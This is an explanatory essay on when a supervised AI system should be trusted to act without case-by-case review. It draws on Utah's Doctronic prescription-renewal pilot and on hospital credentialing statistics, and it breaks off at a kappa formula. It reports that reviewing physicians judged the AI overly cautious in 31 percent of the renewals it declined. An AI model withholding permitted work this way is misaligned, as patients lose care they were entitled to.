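# How many supervised successes should earn an AI system autonomy

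## The decision to stop checking every case

An organisation that hands decisions to an AI system usually starts by having a person check each one. Checking takes time and money, and eventually someone must decide whether the system has done well enough to act without review of each case. Letting it do so is called promotion, and the earlier cases, which the AI decides and a person reviews, are called supervised cases. How many supervised cases should go well before promotion depends partly on how much a finite record can show about future behaviour, which is a statistical question, and partly on how much harm people will accept if the answer is wrong. Hospitals have long faced both questions with surgeons and trainees, and much of the thinking about AI borrows from them.

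In October 2025 Utah signed a pilot agreement with Doctronic, a company that runs an AI health assistant, allowing its software to renew existing prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, including blood-pressure tablets, antidepressants and anticoagulants. The patient proves their identity, photographs the pill bottle and answers questions about side effects, other medicines and recent illness. The software then approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It may not start a drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance. For the first 250 patients, a physician checks each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), published by Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, sets out these terms and is the signed version despite its title.

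The agreement requires the company to measure the share of requests the AI approves, the share of prescriptions that reach the pharmacy, and the agreement rate, which is the share of the AI's decisions that the reviewing physician endorses. But it sets no level that any of these must reach before the physician stops checking every case. The rule specifies only the number of patients, 250. The state can end the pilot at any time and for any reason.

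### Four stages of review

Most plans for withdrawing supervision move through the same stages. At first, a person reviews each decision before it takes effect, so a mistake the reviewer catches wastes only the reviewer's time. In the next stage, a person reviews every decision after it takes effect, as Utah plans for the following 1,000 patients. Mistakes now reach people, though someone should find them soon. How much this later review protects people depends on whether the decision can be undone. A physician who spots a bad 90-day renewal within the week can still phone the patient, but a reviewer who reads about a deleted database the next morning can do little.

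After that, people review only a sample, which under the Utah agreement is 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month. Reviewers can use a sample to estimate how often the system fails, but with a 5 percent sample they miss about nineteen of every twenty failures. In the last stage, which the Utah agreement never reaches, there is no routine review, and people learn of failures only through complaints and incident reports.

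Promotion, as defined above, happens when reviewers stop checking every case and check only a sample. The two public accounts of the pilot disagree about when that happens. The agreement puts it after patient 1,250. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, which draws on interviews with the company's founders, describes a second phase in which the company samples 10 percent of cases, which would put promotion after patient 250.

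### The failure rate on record and the true one

A system that has handled 20 supervised cases without a failure has an observed failure rate of zero. Its true failure rate, the share of cases it would fail over an endless run of similar ones, is unknown and very unlikely to be zero. A system that fails one time in ten has a 12 percent chance of handling 20 cases without a failure (0.9^20), so 20 successes are weak evidence that the true rate is below one in ten.

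The usual way to express this is an upper confidence bound: the highest failure rate that the record cannot rule out at a stated confidence, usually 95 percent. After 20 clean cases it is the rate *p* at which a run that good would have only a 5 percent chance of happening:

(1 − *p*)²⁰ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 14 percent.

If one of the 20 cases fails, the observed failure rate is 5 percent and the upper bound on the true rate is about 22 percent. With no failures in 250 cases, the upper bound is 1.2 percent.

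The 95 percent describes the method used to compute the bound. If someone computed bounds this way for many systems, the true failure rate would be at or below the bound at least 95 times in 100, provided the cases were independent and of the kind the system will handle later. This doesn't mean that this particular system has a 95 percent chance of failing less than 14 percent of the time, a claim that would require some prior view of how good such systems tend to be. The bound is also not an estimate of the failure rate, which may be far lower.

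The arithmetic also assumes that the number of failures is known. Fierce Healthcare reports that in Doctronic's first five months, the company's reviewing physicians agreed with 91 percent of the renewals the AI recommended. After a second physician reviewed the disputed renewals, the share that at least one physician found appropriate rose to 97 percent. The failure rate is 9 percent if one physician's disagreement counts as a failure and 3 percent if both must disagree, and a confidence bound can't determine which definition to use.

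### Two ways to be wrong

A promotion decision can go wrong in two directions. False promotion means promoting a system whose true failure rate is unacceptable. Missed promotion means keeping a system under full review although its true failure rate is acceptable. Both definitions depend on someone having fixed an acceptable and an unacceptable rate in advance. Say, purely for illustration, that 1 percent is acceptable and 10 percent is not, and that the rule is to promote after an unbroken run of successes. The chance of promotion is then:

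| True failure rate | Run of 20 | Run of 50 | Run of 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (acceptable) | 82% | 61% | 8% |
| 10% (unacceptable) | 12% | 0.5% | practically 0 |

Requiring a longer unbroken run of successes excludes more bad systems, but also more good ones. A requirement of 250 perfect cases would reject a system with the acceptable failure rate more than nine times in ten. Rules that allow a few failures over a longer record can admit fewer bad systems and reject fewer good ones, but they require more supervised cases.

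False promotion can harm patients without anyone noticing. In April 2026 Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot, arguing that each refill calls for a fresh look at dose, side effects and interactions, and that patients who go without one may stay on outdated or suboptimal treatment for months or years (Utah Medical Board, 2026). The patient gets the tablets and the pharmacist sees a valid prescription, so nobody has a reason to complain. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a physician was still reviewing every refill in the first phase. That is a fair answer for the patients in that phase, but the board's objection applies fully to those who come after it.

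Withholding autonomy from a system that has earned it also harms people, though they are harder to identify. According to Doctronic's proposal, which is part of the agreement, all but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care physicians in at least some areas, and some counties have none. People wait for appointments, drive long distances or let a prescription lapse, and physicians spend hours on refills that they could spend with patients. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) summarises a broader argument by the legal scholar Nicholson Price. He argues that a system that needs a clinician's oversight can do little for places that lack clinicians, so regulators should also test how AI performs with minimal oversight.

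Nobody yet knows how large this loss is in Utah. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, recorded no serious safety incidents. It also recorded no robust evidence of benefit, because most outcome measures were due in later phases. While a physician approves every renewal, the system saves little physician time, so a supervised phase produces evidence about safety but very little about what is lost by supervising.

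Review can also tire the reviewer. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), a paper on software built around AI agents, warns that approval requests that are too frequent or rushed can make review worse and cancel the gains from delegating. A meta-analysis of 106 experiments, cited in *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), found that people working with AI did better than people alone, but on average worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. Reviewers sometimes miss the AI's errors and sometimes change correct outputs to wrong ones.

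Ezekiel Emanuel, a former White House health adviser, and the investor Vinod Khosla went further in *JAMA* in August 2026. Their essay, as Physicians Practice (2026) quotes it, argues that once AI alone is consistently better than a human alone, having humans correct it will probably make care worse. If so, missed promotion harms patients directly as well as causing delay. But the argument assumes that the system is already known to be consistently better, which is what a supervised record is supposed to establish. The physician Sumant Ranji adds, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, that much of the evidence for superiority concerns separate steps such as choosing tests or following guidelines, often with simulated patients. He cites a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics in which AI support improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not change the rate of treatment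 failure. There is still a case for counting missed promotion as a real harm, but not for skipping the supervised test.

### Why people reach for medicine

Doctors already pass through similar stages. They sit examinations, treat patients under supervision and then practise within limits, and hospitals add their own permissions for particular procedures. *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar, Stern and colleagues, November 2025) proposes putting clinical AI through the same sequence.

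Bressman and colleagues started from the poor fit between generative AI and the rules of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools as medical devices, mostly for narrow tasks. Dattani (2025) explains their reasoning in *From Software to Practitioner*. Device review presumes a fixed algorithm, a short list of uses and a single responsible manufacturer. A general-purpose model changes with each update, can take on tasks nobody listed beforehand, and may combine one company's base model with another's additions. Bressman and colleagues therefore see it as more like a practitioner than a device.

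Under this licensing scheme, an AI would first pass technical tests of defined competences, the counterpart of board examinations, and then work under supervision in accredited centres, an "AI residency". Its licence would name the functions it may perform, for which patients and with how much autonomy. A table published by Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute, extends the parallel with medical licensing. Hospital committees could withdraw a local permission when quality falls below a threshold, the developer would rerun updated tests every year, and a board could put a system on probation or suspend it. The supervising clinician and institution would be liable for high-risk functions, and liability would shift to the developer where the AI acts with more independence.

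Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Emanuel published a more specific version in *JAMA* in April 2026. In an interview with Penn LDI, Bergman described an AI for a rural clinic that has lost its physicians. The AI would first have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three steps of the US medical licensing examination. It would then have to show "adequate performance on a set patient volume", with clinicians reviewing the cases, before receiving a licence limited in scope and renewed every year or two. Bergman did not specify the volume or define "adequate".

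That gap matters more than it may seem, because the examination is weak evidence of how a model will behave with patients. Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, argues that a board-style test is no longer a meaningful benchmark, since models can excel at it and still confabulate, flatter the user or behave erratically with real patients. He compares the Utah pilot to American medicine before the Flexner Report of 1910, which exposed how unevenly medical schools trained their students, and objects that companies now define their own benchmarks and deploy first. If the examination proves little, most of the evidence has to come from the supervised period, so someone has to decide how long it lasts and what counts as passing.

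Most published replies to the proposal address other questions. Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) called it a clever thought experiment in an accompanying editorial, *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*. They accepted its central analogy, that models of this kind err probabilistically, somewhat as people do through gaps in knowledge or lapses of judgement. But they doubted that anyone could assemble a licensing body with the necessary expertise, and they considered liability unsettled. Organised medicine has been less receptive. In June 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA) adopted a policy that AI should be an assistive tool and not an autonomous decision-maker, which would rule out autonomy regardless of a system's record. An AMA resolution (2026), submitted that March, sought model legislation against any independent licence for AI "providers".

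Eleven organisations took a related position in a July 2026 statement published by Public Citizen, but one of their demands is useful to both sides. They want boards to require documentation of when clinicians intervene, override or reject the AI's output, so that nobody assumes oversight exists just because a physician's name is on the file. Both sides need this documentation to judge how the AI performed under supervision.

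### Copies, updates and volume

An AI system differs from a trainee in a few ways that affect the statistics. A hospital that supervises a new surgeon's first few operations is adding a final check to years of training and examination. An AI system comes with much less prior evidence that anyone knows how to interpret, so the decision to trust it depends more on those first few supervised cases.

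Every copy of an AI model also has the same blind spots, whereas those of two doctors differ, so a mistake about one drug interaction will recur with each patient who takes that combination. Supervised cases may easily fail to reveal it. Utah's list has about 190 drugs, so its first 250 patients average little more than one per drug if each patient renews one. A few common drugs are likely to dominate, and some may never come up. Copying also has an advantage, because cases from many sites can count towards a single record as long as the sites run the same version.

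The version of an AI system that physicians checked may not stay in use for long. Mahajan and Bates (2025), in *Clinical artificial intelligence*, stress that clinical AI, unlike earlier medical technologies, is not static. At Doctronic, for example, reviewing physicians judged the AI overly cautious in 31 percent of the cases that it had declined to renew and escalated on clinical grounds. Adam Oskowitz, one of the company's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that it could "tune the system" to approve more. That may well be the right response, but the software that then worked without review would differ from the software the physicians checked, and any renewals it wrongly approved would reach patients. Trainees change too, but not as abruptly as software can.

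The same failure rate causes more failures at higher volume. After 250 cases without a failure, the true failure rate could still be 1.2 percent. A physician with that rate who renews 50 prescriptions a week will make about 30 bad renewals a year, while software that handles a million renewals a year will make 12,000. A rate that a hospital might tolerate in one doctor can therefore be far too high for a system that does the work of thousands. High volume also makes larger tests possible. A surgeon may need years to gather 1,000 cases, whereas a busy AI service could produce them in a day. The main constraint would then be finding physicians with time to check them.

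## How hospitals set case numbers, and how well the numbers work

Hospitals give surgeons permission for each procedure separately because skill at one does not imply skill at another, as the Society of American Gastrointestinal and Endoscopic Surgeons (SAGES) warns in its guideline on endoscopy. Many of these decisions depend partly on a count of cases, similar to the 250 patients in Utah's agreement with Doctronic. Hospitals have had decades to find out how well such counts work.

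### From application to first cases

In credentialing, the first step, the hospital checks the applicant's identity and confirms their licence, training and current competence, with the original source where possible. In the next step, privileging, the hospital decides whether the clinician may do a particular procedure there. The Joint Commission (2025), the main private accreditor of American hospitals, requires each hospital to set criteria for that decision. The criteria must cover relevant training, recommendations from peers or teachers, and data from any other hospital that has reviewed the applicant's work. The medical staff recommends the criteria and the hospital's governing body approves them.

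Every new privilege then starts a period of focused professional practice evaluation (FPPE), in which the hospital looks closely at how the clinician performs that procedure. The manual in force since January 2026 renumbered this requirement but kept its substance, according to the Joint Commission's webinar *Accreditation 360* (2025). The Joint Commission's *Focused Professional Practice Evaluation (FPPE)* allows no exemption for board certification, experience or reputation. Each hospital must define what it will monitor, how it will decide the length of the evaluation and when it needs an outside monitor. The Joint Commission sets no number of cases or pass mark.

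A surgeon under focused professional practice evaluation (FPPE) already has permission to operate, because the evaluation begins on the day the hospital grants the privilege. The hospital can watch the operations, read charts afterwards or talk to colleagues, so oversight may range from full review to occasional sampling.

Hospitals that do watch a surgeon operate usually appoint a proctor. *The current state of surgeon credentialing in the robotic era* (Green, Levy and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes proctors from preceptors. A preceptor teaches, is responsible for the patient and can do the whole operation if necessary. A proctor observes and assesses, but does not scrub in or touch the controls. A proctored case therefore produces evidence about the surgeon but gives the patient little protection. The Utah physician who checks a prescription renewal before it reaches the pharmacy produces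 evidence about the AI system and also protects the patient.

Hospitals often fall short of even these loose rules. Vargas, in *Joint Commission Update 2026*, lists the ten medical-staff failings that Joint Commission surveyors recorded most often in 2025, and two concern focused evaluation. Some hospitals had no record of evaluating newly privileged clinicians. Others had started an evaluation and never finished it, or had used a generic form that did not cover the specific privilege.

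### Where the minimums come from

Colonoscopy has the best-studied minimum. For years the American figure was 140 procedures, which came from a single study of 35 trainees. The gastroenterology curriculum treated 140 as the point when a programme could begin assessing a trainee. The American Society for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy (ASGE) quoted the curriculum's warning that most trainees would need "more (never less)" than the stated number, but many programmes assumed that trainees who had reached 140 were competent.

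Later studies showed that the figure was far too low. Among eleven trainees who performed 770 colonoscopies in 2007 and 2008, none could complete 90 percent of procedures independently after 140, though all could after 500. At the Mayo Clinic, supervisors scored 4,103 colonoscopies by 41 trainees, who reached the passing standard after 275 procedures on average. In a study at several centres, the average was 250. In 2017 the ASGE raised its minimum to about 270. It still warned in its guideline *Privileging, credentialing, and proctoring to perform GI endoscopy* (2017) that an arbitrary number of procedures does not guarantee competence, and it preferred objective criteria and direct observation.

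The revised minimum is thus close to the average number of procedures that trainees needed. A hospital that treats that average as sufficient will promote many slower learners too early, perhaps half of all trainees. In *Is painless colonoscopy associated with trainee learning?*, trainees in the conventional group needed between 72 and 158 procedures before they could reach the end of the colon unaided in at least 90 percent of their latest 20 attempts. A minimum of 72 would have been too low for everyone except the quickest, but raising it to 158 would have kept the quickest under supervision for 86 more cases than necessary.

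The number also depends on the definition of success. The researchers also judged competence for the same trainees and procedures with a CUSUM chart, a running score that moves with each success and failure. This raised the median from 114 cases to 134 in the conventional group, and from 37 to 107 in a second group, which trained on what the study calls painless colonoscopy.

Part of the disagreement among other studies probably has the same cause. Health Imaging's *Colonoscopy proficiency requires minimum of 150 procedures* describes 4,351 colonoscopies in which trainees had to reach the cecum, the far end of the colon, in under 20 minutes. *Predictive factors affecting cecal intubation failure in colonoscopy trainees* followed four trainees through 2,050 procedures with a limit of 15 minutes. The share of successes in each block of 50 cases was:

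| Cases | Limit of 20 minutes | Limit of 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | 71.5% | 62.0% |
| 51–100 | 82.6% | 68.5% |
| 101–150 | 91.3% | 76.0% |
| 151–200 | 94.4% | 80.5% |
| 201–250 | 98.4% | 85.5% |
| 251–300 | | 92.5% |

Trainees passed 90 percent in their third block of cases under the looser time limit, but not until their sixth under the stricter one. The trainees differed too, so the time limit may not explain the whole gap. But a hospital that adopts "150" from the first study also adopts its time limit, even if the committee doesn't realize it.

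The table also shows why these numbers do not transfer directly to AI. A case minimum mainly ensures that a doctor gets enough practice, so its size depends on how fast people learn. An AI system whose software stays fixed doesn't improve by handling supervised cases, and its failure rate on similar cases stays the same throughout the record. The number of cases should therefore depend only on how much evidence the decision needs.

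### ERCP, polyp removal and robotic surgery

ERCP is an endoscopic procedure on the bile ducts and carries more risk than colonoscopy. Professional societies set minimums of 100 to 300 procedures, and some also require trainees to enter the intended duct in 80 to 90 percent of attempts. *EUS and ERCP in the Same Session for Biliary Stones* gives the European figure as 300, but describes it as an estimate and the raw count as a poor measure of experience. In American data on how trainees progress, the average is about 250, and nearer 300 for more difficult cases.

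Even trainees who have done more than that may not be ready. Among 22 trainees from 20 American programmes, the median number of ERCPs done by the end of training was 350, with a range of 125 to 500, and 60 percent of the trainees had reached overall technical competence.

Researchers followed a similar group into independent practice, which few studies of minimum case numbers do. About 74 percent of these trainees had reached technical competence in ERCP by the end of training. In their first year of independent practice, 22 of them did a median of 116 ERCPs each, and most met the quality thresholds. Perhaps the assessment had been stricter than necessary. However, the doctors entered their own data, and newly independent doctors may refer the hardest cases elsewhere.

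Some hospitals have no rule to apply. *Credentialing for ERCP must be improved*, from Becker's ASC, cites a survey in which 21 percent of US hospitals had no written guidelines for granting ERCP privileges and 59 percent had none for renewing them.

A minimum can also come from the settings of a statistical test. *Minimum standards for training in colorectal endoscopic mucosal resection* (Yang, Robalino Gonzaga and colleagues, 2025) reports on 22 advanced trainees learning to remove large, flat polyps from the colon. Supervisors graded 637 procedures, and the researchers concluded that an average trainee needs at least 19 cases to become competent. The median trainee did 32 cases, but only three of the 22 had reached overall competence by the end of the year.

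The method explains most of this contradiction. Yang and colleagues set their CUSUM chart to distinguish a failure rate of 10 percent from one of 20 percent, with a 10 percent risk of error in each direction. A success is 0.9/0.8 = 1.125 times as likely from a trainee with the lower failure rate as from one with the higher. The chart signals competence once the whole record is nine times as likely from the trainee with the lower rate. A trainee who never fails therefore passes at case 19 at the earliest, since 1.125¹⁸ is about 8.3 and 1.125¹⁹ is about 9.4. The study gives the same minimum for five of the eleven component skills, as one would expect if the settings had produced it.

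The same arithmetic makes the low pass rate less alarming. A trainee with two failures in 32 cases has an observed failure rate of 6 percent, which is better than the acceptable rate, but would not yet have passed. Many of the other 19 trainees may have been adequate but had too few cases to prove it, while others may have needed more training. A median of 32 cases is too few to separate the two groups reliably, so a programme that promoted everyone after 19 cases would have been guessing about most of them.

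The case numbers for robotic surgery have even less evidence behind them. A practising surgeon usually completes online modules and a two-day course from Intuitive, which makes the da Vinci robot. The first day is on pigs and the second on cadavers. The surgeon then does some cases with a preceptor and some with a proctor. Green and colleagues report that most hospitals require at least three proctored cases, but that the requirement ranges from none to ten or more. For surgeons who learn during residency, the recommended minimum was 20 cases at the console and 10 as bedside assistant, though a national consensus conference was then reviewing those figures. Green and colleagues offer no outcome data for any of these numbers. The numbers look like expert opinion and local custom, since hospitals with good shared evidence would be unlikely to set such different requirements for the same privilege.

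### Two technologies that outran the training

In the 1990s surgeons eagerly took up laparoscopic gallbladder removal, which is done through small incisions with a camera. Some operated on patients after only a weekend course run by the manufacturer, according to *New technology poses credentialing challenge* (2015), an article for hospital managers. A well-known danger of the operation is that a surgeon working from the camera image can mistake the common bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the gut, for the smaller duct that drains the gallbladder, and cut it. Hospitals soon faced many malpractice suits accusing them of letting unqualified surgeons use the technique.

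In the article, a doctor recalls surgeons who had taken a two-day course in Italy. Some time later, very few said they felt ready to operate, but a very large share said they were doing the procedure independently. Surgeons later turned out to need about 50 cases to become competent. This is one doctor's memory and includes no injury counts, so it can't show how many patients longer supervision would have spared from injury. But it does suggest that these surgeons knew they were unprepared and that nobody made them wait.

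Ordinary privileging was poorly suited to stopping them. The surgical researcher Jason Pradarelli explains in the article that the FDA regulates new drugs strictly but has little oversight of new devices and none of new surgical techniques. That left the decision to hospitals, and a surgeon who already removed gallbladders through an open incision could look fully qualified on paper. Pradarelli adds that surgeons sometimes try a new technique before the credentialing committee has heard of it, and that it can be hard to say when a new device makes an operation a new procedure. Focused evaluation is automatic only for a new privilege. For an existing one, a hospital may start it when someone questions whether the clinician can provide safe care, and by then patients may already have been harmed. AI oversight has the same gap if a company can replace the underlying model and keep the permission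 the old one earned.

A new technique also has few experienced practitioners, so a hospital that required 50 supervised cases from each surgeon would have struggled to find supervisors. A weekend course was available, took little time and provided a certificate.

Similarly, by 2015 critics had linked the da Vinci surgical robot to numerous injuries and were asking whether hospitals had trained and credentialed its users properly. Without the number of operations, a list of injuries can't show that robotic surgery was more dangerous than the alternative, or that more proctoring would have helped. But hospitals could say little in their own defence, because three proctored cases are weak evidence of competence.

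### What a few good cases can hide

If a surgeon completes three cases without a failure, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the true failure rate is 63 percent. A surgeon who fails one time in five has a 51 percent chance of completing three cases without a failure. Proctors also see hesitation, rough handling of tissue and poor planning, so an experienced one may learn more from three operations than the count of failures shows. This is the best argument for requiring so few cases, but it depends entirely on the proctor's judgement and willingness to report it.

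Even a good proctor is unlikely to see a rare injury. Suppose a competent surgeon injures the bile duct once in 200 operations and a poor one does so once in 40. The poor surgeon would get through three proctored cases without an injury 93 percent of the time. Requiring 50 cases would lower that to 28 percent, but a hospital that refused privileges after a single injury would then also turn away 22 percent of competent surgeons.

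The first cases are also unlikely to be typical. Surgeons plan them in advance, and the second day of the robot course is often tailored to them. Choosing straightforward patients is good for those patients, but success in easy cases is weak evidence of success in difficult ones, and the privilege usually covers both. Yang and colleagues measured this kind of selection. Supervisors kept trainees from taking part in 22 of the 637 polyp procedures because the cases were too difficult. These were only 3.5 percent of the procedures, but they were the ones in which an unsupervised doctor would be most likely to fail.

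Proctors may also have reasons to be lenient. Robert Wachter, who later helped write one of the proposals for licensing clinical AI, says in *New technology poses credentialing challenge* that collegiality makes it hard for one surgeon to call another unqualified. A proctor from the same department will keep working with the surgeon and relying on them for referrals and holiday cover. Many hospitals therefore bring in outside proctors who don't know the surgeon.

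Using an outside proctor avoids the bias of friendship but not financial conflicts of interest. Intuitive, which sells the robot, also runs the basic course and, for surgeons trained in residency, awards the certificate they show to hospitals. In Green and colleagues' review, two of the four authors disclose consulting or teaching work for Intuitive. This doesn't prove that anyone lowered a standard, but a company that profits from each new user is a poor choice to decide who is ready. Doctronic's own physicians reviewed its renewals, which raises the same concern.

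Requiring only a number of successes also sets no point at which a surgeon fails. If the rule is "three successful proctored cases" and a surgeon does badly in the second, the natural response is to schedule another. Given enough attempts, a surgeon who fails half the time will get three good reports. To work as a test, the rule needs a limit on failures and a set consequence for reaching it. Utah's 250-patient rule has the same weakness.

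### Why hospitals keep the numbers

Hospitals still have good reasons to keep minimums. A clerk can check whether a surgeon has done 20 cases, and a surgeon who has done only 12 can't dispute the result. Without a number, the committee has to judge each applicant, and the most senior and profitable applicants are the hardest to refuse. A crude minimum that applies to everyone may protect patients better than a more careful standard that the committee waives for friends.

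Minimums also guard against relying on trainees' self-assessment, which studies have found unreliable. Of the 19 polyp trainees who completed Yang and colleagues' final questionnaire, 18 felt comfortable doing the procedure independently, although only three of the full group of 22 had demonstrated competence. In an early study of colonoscopy, first-year trainees mistakenly believed that they had reached the end of the colon in 5.7 percent of cases, so they could not have reported those failures.

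A required number of cases also forces training programmes to provide them. When Yang and colleagues invited 72 programmes that advertised polyp-removal training, 41 replied, and 25 of those declined because they did not expect their trainees to do more than ten cases in the year. Their graduates could still truthfully say they had trained in the procedure. A minimum of 30 cases would have revealed how little practice they'd had, though meeting it would not have proved them competent.

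Hospitals get most of these benefits if they use the number as intended in the older curriculum, as a minimum that applicants must reach before they can apply. The number works badly when the committee stops assessing applicants once they reach it. A minimum would also stop an AI company from declaring its system ready after a lucky first week, but the decision to promote would still need a separate test.

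### Judging how much help a trainee needs

Medical educators have been moving from case counts towards entrustment, in which supervisors judge how much oversight a trainee still needs for a given task. The education researcher Olle ten Cate introduced the main unit, the entrustable professional activity. This is a defined piece of clinical work, such as admitting a patient or performing a routine operation, that supervisors can hand over once they trust the trainee to do it. On the usual scale, the trainee first watches, then does the task with a supervisor in the room, then with one on call, then alone, and finally supervises others.

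The AMA's *What does it mean to be supervised?* describes the paradox that patients deserve experienced clinicians, but clinicians become experienced only by treating patients. Ten Cate sees supervision as the answer. Gradual entrustment lets trainees gain experience while someone else can still prevent the worst mistakes.

Yang and colleagues' study shows how this can work. A trainee scored 4 for completing a step without instruction, 3 for needing a few verbal cues, 2 for needing many cues or hands-on help, and 1 if the supervisor had to take over. A score of 3 or 4 counted as a success. These grades still depend on the supervisor, but it is harder to misreport a takeover out of kindness than to inflate a general opinion of someone's ability. Scoring each step also revealed differences that a single count would have hidden. Nine of the 22 trainees passed on judging a polyp's shape, but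 only three on cutting it out. A hospital could let the other six judge shape unsupervised and keep a supervisor present for the cutting.

Supervisors can still be too lenient when they rate trainees by entrustment, and may be more lenient than with other ratings. In a group of eleven ERCP trainees rated this way, all reached competence on the overall supervision scale, with a median of only 15 rated procedures each, while 60 and 74 percent reached technical competence in the larger American groups. The groups and rating tools differed, so these eleven may simply have been better trainees. But if everyone passes on a scale, a pass gives little reassurance that the next trainee is competent.

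It also works best where one supervisor sees a trainee often enough to judge them, which is normal in residency but much less common afterwards. The AMA notes that no consistent standards exist for supervising physicians outside training. So a resident may move through several levels of oversight over years, while an established surgeon learning to use a robot gets a two-day course and a few observed cases.

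People reviewing an AI's decisions could easily use the same scale, by recording whether they accepted a decision as it stood, made a small correction or had to replace it. The supervisor's overall judgement is harder to reproduce, because nobody has the kind of experience with a newly released AI model that supervisors have with trainees. Someone who has watched a trainee handle 30 cases can guess how the trainee would handle an unfamiliar one, partly from having been a trainee and having taught many others. They will also have noticed whether the trainee asks for help when unsure.

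## Deciding what counts as a success and how much failure to accept

For a required number of supervised cases to be a real test, the committee has to define success and failure before the first one. If it waits until the results are in, the company can argue for whichever definitions its system passes.

### What one case is

A patient who asks the renewal software for five drugs could count as one case or as five. If the software gets 1 percent of prescriptions wrong and its errors are independent, about 5 percent of such patients will receive at least one bad renewal. Under a 2 percent limit, the software would pass if the committee counts prescriptions but fail if the committee counts patients.

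The errors are unlikely to be independent. Software that overlooks a new kidney diagnosis may get several of that patient's drugs wrong at once, and five correct renewals for one healthy patient are weaker evidence than five for different patients. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a framework for deciding when a business can deploy an AI agent, matches the unit of analysis to the claim being made. Generalising to new patients requires treating each patient's cases as a cluster, and running the AI several times on one case doesn't produce several cases.

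The committee also has to decide which kinds of task count toward the same record. *Trust Before Autonomy* (Angelidis, Evangelatos and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses published tests of AI agents that interpret satellite data. On one disaster-mapping benchmark, the top-ranked agent was right on 59 percent of tasks that needed only optical images, 34 percent of those that needed radar and 17 percent of those that combined multispectral images with elevation and slope. Human performance is uneven too, and medical educators have long known that a physician's performance on one case does not predict performance on the next. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites a study of 6,342 medical students in which about 80 percent of the error variance was at the item level.

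A combined record can therefore hide a weak class of cases. After 250 clean renewals, the upper confidence bound is 1.2 percent. But if 240 of them were for blood-pressure tablets and ten for anticoagulants, the bound for anticoagulants alone is 26 percent. Separate records for all 190 drugs on Utah's list would take too many cases, so a committee has to group them. Grouping by what can go wrong seems more useful than grouping by medical specialty. For instance, one class could be drugs that need a recent blood test, and another could be drugs that are dangerous to stop suddenly. The committee could then give the software autonomy for one class and keep reviewing its renewals in the rest.

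### What to compare the decision with

The reference standard can be one reviewer's opinion, a panel's verdict or what eventually happened to the patient. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) notes that standards vary widely in rigour, from diagnostic codes already in the chart to the consensus of an expert panel. Developers often pick a cheap one or don't report their choice. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* covers 167 datasets used to test AI on eye images. Of these, 17 percent were labelled by one person, 26 percent by two and 25 percent by three or more. The number of labellers was unspecified for the rest.

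Outcomes look like the best standard, since they are what patients care about. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* ranks standards with a known relationship to clinical outcome highest, and ranks a reading centre's grading lower if its link to outcome is unsettled. Researchers have tied some grades of diabetic eye disease to later loss of vision, so a grader's label can stand in for the outcome. Prescription renewal probably has no equally good substitute for outcomes.

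The Kenyan trial that Ranji cites shows that expert ratings can improve without a clear improvement in patient outcomes. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, analyses 9,347 patient visits to 103 clinical officers who were randomised to work with or without AI advice. Experts who reviewed 2,000 of the visits were more likely to find the treatment plan appropriate when the officer had AI advice (odds ratio 1.71). Treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent in the other group. After adjustment, the odds ratio for treatment failure was 0.77, with a confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.08, so the result is compatible with anything from a large benefit to a slight harm.

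Perhaps the experts were rewarding better notes, or perhaps the plans really were better but most of these patients would have recovered within two weeks anyway. Outcomes are generally a weak measure of decisions, because many bad decisions do no visible damage and some good ones are followed by a bad result. A promotion test that relied on outcomes alone would need an enormous number of cases. A panel is more practical, as long as someone also follows the patients to check whether the panel's verdicts predict outcomes.

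### How often experts agree with each other

Whether Doctronic's 91 percent agreement rate is good depends on how often two physicians would agree on the same renewals. If they would also agree on 91 percent, the AI is doing about as well as a colleague would, but if they would agree on 99 percent, it is doing much worse.

How often physicians agree depends heavily on the task. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), physicians who scored the same answers agreed 67 percent of the time on one set of diagnostic cases and 95 percent on a set of management cases. Agreement on three other tasks was 77, 88 and 92 percent. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether an AI's answer met a stated criterion, and found that the physicians disagreed on 22.5 percent of cases. They agreed when an answer was clearly good or bad but disagreed when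 it was borderline. Pathologists show the same pattern. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a concordance of 75 percent for breast biopsies overall, but only 48 percent for borderline ones.

The physician's identity explained only 2.4 percent of the variation in these judgements, so replacing the strictest and most lenient reviewers would not have helped much. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. A hospital can therefore reduce disagreement somewhat by giving reviewers the full record, though missing context and ambiguous wording explained only about 3 percent of the variance.

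Each reviewer's strictness can matter more when there are only a few reviewers. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) compared three human raters and four AI judges on 50 answers. All four AI judges were more lenient than the stricter of the two independent clinicians. A company that chooses its own reviewer, human or AI, can therefore influence its safety figures.

Raw agreement also flatters any system that is usually right. Two reviewers who each endorse 90 percent of decisions at random will agree 82 percent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

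κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

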